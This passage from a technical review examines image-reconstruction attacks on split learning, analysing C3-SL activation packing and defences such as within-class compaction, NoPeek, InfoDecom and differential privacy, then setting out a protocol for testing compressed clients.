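Hsieh, Chuang and Wu (2022), in *C3-SL*, leave each activation at its full length and pack several into one payload. The method rests on circular convolution, an operation that mixes two lists of *d* numbers into a third:

(*K* ⊛ *z*)ₜ = Σᵤ *K*ᵤ *z*₍ₜ₋ᵤ₎,

where positions wrap around from the end of the list to the beginning. If *K* is a list of random numbers, called a key, every number in the result is a random-looking mixture of the whole activation *z*. Two similar activations mixed with different keys give results that are nearly perpendicular, which is why the server can partly separate them after the client adds them together.

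To pack *n* activations, the client and server proceed as follows:

1. Before training, they agree on *n* random keys, *K*₁ to *K*ₙ, each of length 1. The keys never change.
2. The client convolves each activation with its own key, an operation called binding, and sends the sum *S* = *K*₁ ⊛ *z*₁ + … + *K*ₙ ⊛ *z*ₙ. This has *d* numbers, the same as a single activation.
3. To recover activation *i*, the server applies circular correlation with *K*ᵢ, which approximately reverses the binding. Written ⊙, it is defined by (*K* ⊙ *S*)ₜ = Σᵤ *K*ᵤ *S*₍ₜ₊ᵤ₎.
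4. The server passes all *n* recovered activations through its own layers.

Traffic falls by a factor of *n*. The recovered activation is

*ẑ*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ ⊙ (*K*ᵢ ⊛ *z*ᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *K*ᵢ ⊙ (*K*ⱼ ⊛ *z*ⱼ).

The first term is the right activation with some distortion, because correlation does not reverse binding exactly. The second is cross-talk from the other activations in the group.

Hsieh and colleagues do not calculate how large these errors are, but the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a set of frequencies, makes it simple. Binding multiplies each frequency of the activation by the same frequency of the key, and unbinding multiplies it again by the key's complex conjugate. Marking transforms with a tilde and conjugates with an asterisk, each frequency of the recovered activation is

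|*K̃*ᵢ|² *z̃*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *K̃*ᵢ\* *K̃*ⱼ *z̃*ⱼ.

For a random key, |*K̃*ᵢ|² averages 1, so *z*ᵢ comes through at the right strength on average. But |*K̃*ᵢ|² also has a variance of about 1, which adds a squared error of roughly ‖*z*ᵢ‖². In the second term, the product of the two keys averages zero and has a mean squared size of 1, so each other activation *z*ⱼ adds a squared error of ‖*z*ⱼ‖². If all the activations have similar lengths, the sum of squares of the cross-talk is *n* − 1 times that of the signal, and that of the total error is about *n* times. The cosine similarity between *ẑ*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ is then about 1/√(*n* + 1).

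The table sets these estimates beside the accuracy that Hsieh and colleagues measured. Without compression, accuracy was 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and 63.1% on CIFAR-100.

| Activations packed | Cross-talk relative to signal | Cosine similarity | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.45 | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.33 | 89.9% | 62.8% |
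| 16 | 15 | 0.24 | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The activations the server recovers are about as poor as those it would recover from a random projection at the same compression ratio. The classifier still works because the network is trained with the cross-talk present.

### Why the keys do not remove the cross-talk

An honest-but-curious server has the keys, because it needs them to run its own layers, but it cannot recover all 16 activations in a group exactly from the sum and the keys alone. The group contains *nd* numbers and the sum only *d*, so infinitely many groups of activations would produce the same sum. If the group held a single activation, the server could divide out the key and remove almost all of the distortion.

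An attacker who knows something about images can do better. Packing projects a whole group of activations from *nd* numbers to *d* using a fixed linear map, which the server has, so the argument from compressed sensing applies here too. An attacker with a good image generator and a good copy of the client's layers could search for a set of images whose activations, once bound and added, match the sum.

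The cross-talk also differs from the noise that some defences add, because the other activations in the group determine it completely. An attacker with rough estimates of those activations could bind them to their keys, subtract them from the sum and unbind the remainder. A better estimate of one activation would then improve the estimates of the others.

Repetition could also help the server. If the client shuffles its images between epochs, each image appears with different neighbours each time. Late in training, when the client's layers change slowly, averaging several recovered copies of one image's activation would cancel part of the cross-talk. The server would first have to work out which copies belonged to the same image.

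No one appears to have published a test of a learned decoder on C3-SL. Hsieh and colleagues measured accuracy, memory and computation, and Cihangiroglu and colleagues discussed the method but did not attack it. To adapt SDAR to C3-SL, the server would only need to pack and unpack the substitute encoder's outputs with the same keys, so that they contained similar cross-talk, and train its decoder on the result.

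Such a test would need an unpacked baseline at the same cut. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the client ran VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, up to its fourth pooling layer. The activation there has only 2×2 spatial positions per channel and may be hard to invert even without packing.

Related methods use binding for privacy, but they depend on a secret. In *Deploying Convolutional Networks on Untrusted Platforms Using 2D Holographic Reduced Representations*, Alam, Raff and colleagues (2022) use it to disguise a network's inputs and outputs from the company whose computers run it. They call this heuristic security and report that it withstood their attacks. That finding does not carry over to C3-SL, because the server holds every key.

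## Defences that target leakage directly

A client that only shrinks its payload has little control over which information it removes. Other defences aim at the information a reconstruction depends on. To define that information, write *p* for the payload, *x* for the image and *y* for its label. The label is a function of the image, so the chain rule of mutual information gives

I(*x*; *p*) = I(*y*; *p*) + I(*x*; *p* | *y*).

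I(*y*; *p*) measures how much the payload reveals about the class, which is the information the classifier needs. I(*x*; *p* | *y*) measures how much it reveals about the image to someone who already knows the class. With ten equally common classes, I(*y*; *p*) is at most 3.3 bits, and a decoder with only those bits could return nothing more specific than a typical picture of the class. Any further detail a decoder recovers about the private image comes from I(*x*; *p* | *y*).

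An ideal defence would preserve I(*y*; *p*) and reduce I(*x*; *p* | *y*) to zero. Nobody can compute these quantities reliably for real images, so each defence penalises or limits something easier to measure.

### Within-class compaction

Cihangiroglu and colleagues combine LightSplit's random projection with a penalty called within-class compaction. In a batch, let *S*_c be the images of class *c* and *μ*_c the mean of their payloads. The penalty is

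L_WCC = Σ_c (1/|*S*_c|) Σ_{i ∈ *S*_c} ‖*p*_i − *μ*_c‖².

The client minimises the classification loss plus λ · L_WCC, where λ weights the penalty. If every payload in a class were identical, the penalty would be zero and the payload would reveal only the class.

The client has the labels and the payloads, so it can compute the penalty itself. When the server returns the gradient of the classification loss, the client adds λ times the gradient of the penalty and backpropagates the sum through its own layers. The messages between client and server keep their usual form and size.

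The penalty is only loosely related to I(*x*; *p* | *y*). If the client's layers learn to multiply every payload by 0.1, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value, but a decoder can multiply by ten and lose nothing. The penalty also has no effect on an image that is the only one of its class in the batch, which is the case for about 28% of the images in a batch of 128 drawn from 100 classes.

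### SDAR against compaction

The table shows how SDAR performed against the projection at three compaction weights. Each cell gives the SSIM and then the MSE.

| Form and cut | Ratio | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, level 4 | 8 | 0.524 / 0.0163 | 0.374 / 0.0263 | 0.527 / 0.0191 |
| | 16 | 0.465 / 0.0182 | 0.344 / 0.0276 | 0.106 / 0.0692 |
| | 32 | 0.347 / 0.0243 | 0.057 / 0.1015 | −0.044 / 0.1486 |
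| U-shaped, level 7 | 8 | 0.360 / 0.0303 | 0.118 / 0.0719 | 0.090 / 0.1100 |
| | 16 | 0.168 / 0.0499 | 0.098 / 0.0827 | 0.077 / 0.0899 |
| | 32 | 0.084 / 0.0998 | 0.103 / 0.0742 | 0.123 / 0.0735 |
| Vanilla, level 4 | 8 | 0.495 / 0.0170 | 0.519 / 0.0195 | 0.081 / 0.1013 |
| | 16 | 0.425 / 0.0202 | 0.121 / 0.0855 | 0.075 / 0.0948 |
| | 32 | 0.382 / 0.0227 | 0.240 / 0.0350 | 0.234 / 0.0419 |
| Vanilla, level 7 | 8 | 0.342 / 0.0322 | 0.253 / 0.0393 | 0.100 / 0.0748 |
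| | 16 | 0.330 / 0.0294 | 0.199 / 0.0461 | 0.124 / 0.0622 |
| | 32 | 0.250 / 0.0377 | 0.181 / 0.0500 | 0.109 / 0.0732 |

The most striking drop is at level 4 in the U-shaped form, where a weight of 0.01 at a ratio of 32 reduced the SSIM from 0.347 to 0.057. But the MSE was 0.1015, well above the 0.065 or so that an attacker would get by guessing a flat grey square, so the attack had broken down. In the vanilla form, compaction at the same setting lowered the SSIM by more than a third, from 0.382 to 0.240, with an MSE of 0.0350. The client trains the same way in both forms, so the vanilla result is a better guide to what the payload contained.

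Higher compression did not always reduce measured leakage. At level 7 in the U-shaped form with a weight of 0.1, the MSE fell from 0.110 to 0.090 and then 0.074 as the ratio rose from 8 to 32. All three errors are worse than the grey square's, so the attack failed at every ratio despite this trend. The result at level 4 in the vanilla form with the same weight is more worrying for a client, because the attack failed at ratios of 8 and 16 but recovered some structure at 32, where the SSIM was 0.234. Each figure comes from a single run, and the failures at 8 and 16 may reflect SDAR's training more than the payload.

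The most consistent evidence that compaction works comes from level 7 in the vanilla form. At every ratio, each increase in the weight lowered the SSIM and raised the MSE. With a weight of 0.01, the errors stayed between 0.039 and 0.050, so compaction had made the attack less accurate but had not stopped it.

The effect at that weight was smaller for the reference decoder. Its SSIM fell from 0.440 to 0.375 at a ratio of 8, from 0.376 to 0.323 at 16 and from 0.314 to 0.300 at 32. With a weight of 0.1 and a ratio of 32, the SSIM was 0.176 and the PSNR was 10.1 dB. A grey square would score about 11.9 dB. A decoder trained properly on true pairs should at least match that, so this run probably failed too.

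Cihangiroglu and colleagues' headline claim of up to seven times less reconstruction comes from this decoder. At a ratio of 16 and a weight of 0.1, its LPIPS was 7.2 times the uncompressed value. It was already 6.3 times that value without compaction, so compaction contributed little.

### What the projection and compaction cost

The next table gives test accuracy (%) when ten clients share the same first layers and split ResNet-18 at the deeper of two cuts. "Fixed" and "learned" are LightSplit's two kinds of lift-back.

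| Dataset and compressor | Uncompressed | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LightSplit fixed | 87.2 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LightSplit learned | 87.2 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10, channel bottleneck | 87.2 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100, LightSplit fixed | 59.5 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100, LightSplit learned | 59.5 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-100, channel bottleneck | 59.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 49.4 |

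Cihangiroglu and colleagues say that LightSplit retains more than 95% of the baseline accuracy at up to 32-fold compression. But on CIFAR-100 at 32-fold, it retained only 86% to 88%, though it still did better than the bottleneck. Accuracy fell much more at the shallower cut, where the client has 9,536 weights instead of 83,520. There, the fixed version lost 10.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8-fold compression and 16.9 points at 32-fold, probably because such a small client can't adapt well to the projection.

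Compaction reduced accuracy only slightly when the clients shared their first layers at the deeper cut. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 8, the fixed version lost 5.0% of the baseline accuracy without compaction and 7.5% with a weight of 0.01. When each client kept its own first layers, the uncompressed accuracy was 78.3%. The fixed version lost 9.1% of that without compaction, 33% with a weight of 0.01 and nearly half with a weight of 0.1. The learned version lost 70% with a weight of 0.01, which left an accuracy of about 23%. One likely reason for these larger losses is that each client pulls its payloads towards its own class means, so the server has to interpret ten different codes.

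Sharing the first layers avoids this loss but requires clients to exchange weights. If the server handles the exchange, it can read the weights and use the stronger attacks that depend on them. Cihangiroglu and colleagues treat attacks on shared weights as a separate threat that LightSplit does not address.

Too much compaction can also stop a network from learning. In the UnSplit experiments, with a weight of 0.1 at the deeper cut, the MNIST classifier reached only 11% accuracy at a ratio of 16 and 10% at a ratio of 32, no better than guessing. At a ratio of 8, training failed in the same way with some random matrices but not with others.

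Even perfect compaction would reveal the average image of each class, which Cihangiroglu and colleagues describe as the privacy floor of their method. An average image of a horse is harmless, but in face recognition each class is a person, and the class average may be a good likeness of that person. Compaction may also help a server in the U-shaped form infer labels, because it makes the payloads of each class cluster together. Cihangiroglu and colleagues leave label inference outside their scope.

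### NoPeek and ordinary regularisation

NoPeek, which Vepakomma and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises statistical dependence between images and activations. Its measure is the distance correlation. For a batch, the client computes it as follows:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of images and puts the results in a table. It makes a second table of the distances between the corresponding activations.
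2. In each table, it subtracts the row mean and the column mean from every entry and adds back the overall mean. Call the results *A* and *B*.
3. It computes dCor² = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²).

The score is high when images that look alike have similar activations, and over a whole distribution it is zero only if images and activations are independent. Multiplying the activations by a constant doesn't change it, so the client's layers cannot lower this penalty just by shrinking their output. Random projection would not lower it much either, because it roughly preserves distances.

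Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR against a client that minimised

(1 − α) · (classification loss) + α · dCor(*x*, *z*).

They assumed the server knew about the defence and added the same penalty to the substitute encoder's loss, so it also learned to decorrelate its outputs. The client trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 using vanilla split learning, with the network split at level 7.

| α | SDAR's MSE | Training accuracy |
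|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.6% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that decorrelation is not a viable defence, because SDAR's images remained recognisable even at α = 0.8, where accuracy had fallen sharply. That conclusion seems too strong for moderate values of α. At α = 0.4, the squared error almost doubled, while training accuracy fell by two points. A typical pixel was off by 20% of the brightness range instead of 15%. NoPeek therefore weakened this attack without stopping it. The accuracy figures are for the images the network trained on, so accuracy on new images could have fallen by a different amount.

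Zhu and colleagues also tested general methods for preventing overfitting, which had weakened some other privacy attacks. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at each training step. Increasing that share from zero to 80% raised SDAR's MSE only from 0.0220 to 0.0250, while training accuracy fell from 96.3% to 40.2%. Penalties on the size of the weights, known as ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ regularisation, had no clear effect, with the MSE on CIFAR-10 staying between 0.0208 and 0.0231, compared with 0.0212 without them. They explain that the server can apply the same regularisation to its substitute encoder, which then imitates the regularised client.

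### Training against a simulated attacker

ResSFL, from 2022, takes a more direct approach, known as attacker-aware training. The defender trains a decoder *r* to reconstruct images from the activations and trains the client's layers *f* to make that decoder fail. In its simplest form, the decoder minimises MSE(*x*, *r*(*f*(*x*))), while the client's layers minimise

classification loss − λ · MSE(*x*, *r*(*f*(*x*))).

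ResSFL does this attacker-aware training in advance and gives clients the resistant layers as a starting point. Semenov and colleagues cite a 27% computational overhead for such training. They also object that these defences assume an attacker with access to the client's weights, which a server in split learning doesn't normally have. That assumption makes the test harder for the defender, so it is not a weakness in the protection.

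A bigger concern is that the client's layers learn to defeat one particular decoder. They can raise its error by removing information, but also by changing the code faster than the decoder can adapt, or by using a code that the decoder's architecture handles poorly. An attacker who trains a larger decoder afterwards might recover much of the image. Zhu and colleagues did not test SDAR against attacker-aware training, so it is not known whether this defence resists that attack.

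### InfoDecom: removing information before adding noise

Noise can hide details, but a shallow client sends so many details that hiding them all takes enough noise to ruin the classifier. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, propose removing unnecessary information first so that less noise is needed. Their method is for split inference and has three parts:

1. The client divides the image into 8×8 blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. This turns each block into 64 coefficients, from broad areas of brightness to fine texture. The client deletes the low-frequency coefficients, which matter most to human vision, and runs its layers on the rest.
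2. During training, a clustering penalty reduces the squared distance between the activations of randomly paired images. It resembles within-class compaction but ignores the labels, so only the classification loss keeps the classes apart.
3. The client adds Gaussian noise to the activation before sending it.

The noise has standard deviation

σ = det(*J*ᵀ*J*)^(1/(2*d*)) / (e^*F* · √(2πe)),

where *d* is here the number of values in the image, and *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the image. The numerator is an average of how strongly the client's layers magnify small changes in the image. *F* is the permitted leakage, and lowering it by 1 multiplies the noise by about 2.7. According to Deng and colleagues, *F* gives a lower bound on an attacker's reconstruction error. If the client's layers shrink their output, the noise shrinks by the same factor, so the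 ratio of signal to noise doesn't change.

The formula works poorly for compressed payloads. If the payload has fewer numbers than the image, some changes to the image don't change the payload, so the determinant is zero. The formula then sets the noise to zero, even though the payload may reveal everything else about the image. Deng and colleagues use a diagonal approximation to save time, which also avoids the zero and gives more noise.

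The attack used a standard convolutional decoder against a ResNet-18 whose client ran only the first convolutional layer. The table shows how removing each part of the defence changes the results on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Accuracy | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with 54 of 64 coefficients kept | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without deleting coefficients | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without the clustering penalty | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
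| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Deleting ten coefficients per block let the client meet the same noise target with over ten points more accuracy, which supports the main idea, but neither the clustering penalty nor the noise changed the attack's error by more than about 2%. Deleting more coefficients had a much larger effect. With 41 kept, the MSE rose to 0.150 and accuracy fell to 69.1%, and with 32 kept, accuracy was 36.5%.

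The errors look large because the pixel values run from −1 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.0843 becomes 0.021, about the same as SDAR's error on uncompressed activations at level 7. With the complete defence at its default setting, an attacker could therefore still reconstruct inputs fairly accurately, though from a much shallower cut and with more access than SDAR had. Processing a CelebA portrait with the defence took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.26 for the client's layers alone.

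### Differential privacy in training and in activations

What differential privacy protects depends on where the client adds noise. In January 2022, Gawron and Stubbings added noise to the client's gradients and ran FSHA on MNIST.

The reconstructions with ε = 10 were poor after 10,000 steps but very accurate by 100,000. With ε = 0.5, they were still much worse after 100,000 steps, although the error was falling. The claim that FSHA succeeds at any ε therefore depends on extrapolation for the strictest setting.

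Noise in the gradients stops the trained network from memorising individual examples, but it doesn't hide the activation of each image, which the client still sends to the server. FSHA only needs to train the client's layers towards its target, and the noise must allow some training for the network to be useful. FSHA's ability to work despite the noise is now mainly of historical interest, because clients can detect the attack, but gradient noise also leaves the activations exposed to passive attacks.

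Gawron and Stubbings also compressed the images themselves before training, using principal component analysis, which describes each image by its position along a few directions of greatest variation. With two or four components, the faces FSHA recovered from CelebA were no longer identifiable, though some distinctive features could remain. They did not report the classifier's accuracy on these images.

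The alternative is to add noise to the activations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*. They increased the noise by lowering ε for the activations from 5 to 0.1. The noise prevented reconstruction only at 0.1, where accuracy was 39%, compared with 51% without protection. Their attack searches for an image that reproduces both the activations and the client's weight updates, which clients also share in this form of split learning. A learned decoder might tolerate a different amount of noise.

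Zhu and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot work here because it requires the activation to stay nearly the same whatever image the client uses, which would prevent the server from determining what the image shows. The argument is sound for a guarantee that hides the whole image at a small ε. A weaker guarantee that hides only small differences between images could keep the network useful, but it would leave the image's general appearance exposed.

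Some methods try to make the noise less damaging by training a network to repair the activation before the client sends it. In *DiffusedSplitFed*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) add noise to the activations and pass them through a denoising network. They tested this on the task of outlining structures such as skin lesions in medical images. They measured accuracy by IoU, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area they cover together. The table compares average results over ten runs for the undefended system and the simplest version of the defence.

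| Images | IoU, undefended / defended | PSNR of the attack (dB) | SSIM of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.887 / 0.903 | 20.8 / 16.2 | 0.845 / 0.692 |
| Embryos | 0.887 / 0.898 | 20.2 / 17.5 | 0.762 / 0.537 |
| Ultrasound | 0.878 / 0.886 | 17.5 / 15.6 | 0.754 / 0.682 |

The attacker trained a new decoder on the defended activations and the original images, which makes it a reference decoder and a fair test of what those activations contained. The defence reduced reconstruction quality on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Plain noise gave much lower accuracy. On skin lesions, limiting the size of the activations and adding even a little noise (σ = 0.005) lowered the IoU to between 0.76 and 0.80.

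But Shiranthika and Saeedi's attack used only activations from the first round of training and had no access to the denoising network's weights. That network trains partly to reproduce the original activation, so its output may become more revealing in later rounds as it improves. The defence also increases the total number of weights from 7.8 million to 13.6 million.

### Fully connected client layers

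In December 2024, Semenov and colleagues proposed changing the architecture of the client's layers instead of adding a penalty or noise. They extend their proof about rotated data to a malicious server that knows the starting weights and sends arbitrary gradients. If the client first multiplies its data by a secret, fixed rotation, that server still can't determine the data's original orientation. A similar ambiguity affects the hidden values that enter a linear cut layer.

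The exact result does not hold for Adam, a widely used training method that scales each weight's update separately. None of these results covers a server that starts with similar images, as in the SDAR and FORA attacks.

Semenov and colleagues report that fully connected clients defeated UnSplit and FSHA without losing accuracy on the main task. FSHA uses auxiliary images, so the theorem alone does not explain why it failed. A passive attack with a fully connected substitute encoder might still succeed.

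Fully connected layers can also be large for a small device. A single layer that maps the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 outputs has about 1.6 million weights, compared with 83,520 for the larger ResNet-18 client in the LightSplit experiments.

### Encryption and secret sharing

Unlike the methods above, cryptography can hide the activation from the server. With homomorphic encryption, the client sends an encrypted activation, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and only the client can read the result. The server then has no readable activations on which to train a discriminator or run a decoder.

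Zhu and colleagues consider these schemes too computationally demanding for training deep networks. They explain that the schemes basically support only addition and multiplication, so the server has to approximate every other operation, such as setting negative values to zero. The server also has to carry out the backward pass on encrypted numbers.

Secret sharing divides the activation *z* between parties who must not cooperate. For example, the client can draw a random list *s*, then send *s* to one server and *z* − *s* to another. With suitable arithmetic, each share on its own looks like random noise. The servers can apply linear layers to their shares separately, but they must exchange messages for the other operations. FedVS, from 2023, uses secret sharing to protect the outputs that clients upload.

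Zhu and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used secure multi-party computation to protect split learning, and they expect the extra computation and traffic to cancel out split learning's advantages. Cihangiroglu and colleagues describe cryptographic methods as orders of magnitude slower. Neither team measured this overhead, and it might be acceptable for a small network or a few sensitive layers. If encryption makes the payload much larger, it would also cancel much of the saving from compression.

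### Testing a compressed system

The failures in these experiments suggest how to test a client that compresses its activations, with or without another defence:

1. **Train the attack on the payload.** Run the compressor and any penalty on both the client's layers and the substitute encoder, as Zhu and colleagues did with NoPeek. Give the attacker everything the server knows, including the projection matrix, and search for settings that suit the payload. A random projection also calls for a decoder with a fully connected layer at the front.

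2. **Train a reference decoder on true pairs.** Keep the images used for scoring out of its training set. If the substitute decoder gets worse as compression rises but the reference decoder does not, the payload still contains the information and a better attack may recover it.

3. **Repeat every ratio with several seeds.** Vary the starting weights of the client and the attacker and, for a projection, the random matrix. On CIFAR-10 at level 7 in the vanilla form, Zhu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.0019 in SDAR's MSE. With five runs per ratio and the same spread, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.0012, so a gap of 0.002 could still be chance.

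4. **Report several scores beside accuracy.** Measure pixel error, a perceptual score such as LPIPS and, for faces, how often a recognition system picks the right person from a gallery. Measure the task accuracy of the same trained network on new images. Include an uncompressed client at the same cut, so that readers can see both the privacy gained and the accuracy lost.

5. **Check that the attack has not collapsed.** Compare its error with that of the average training image, which requires no payload. Then give the decoder payloads that belong to other images. If its score doesn't fall, it is ignoring the payload. In one InfoDecom test on CelebA, the MSE rose to 1.10 and the reconstructions came out almost entirely red or blue. On pixel values from −1 to 1, a flat grey picture can't have an error above 1, so that score measures a broken decoder and not the privacy of the faces.
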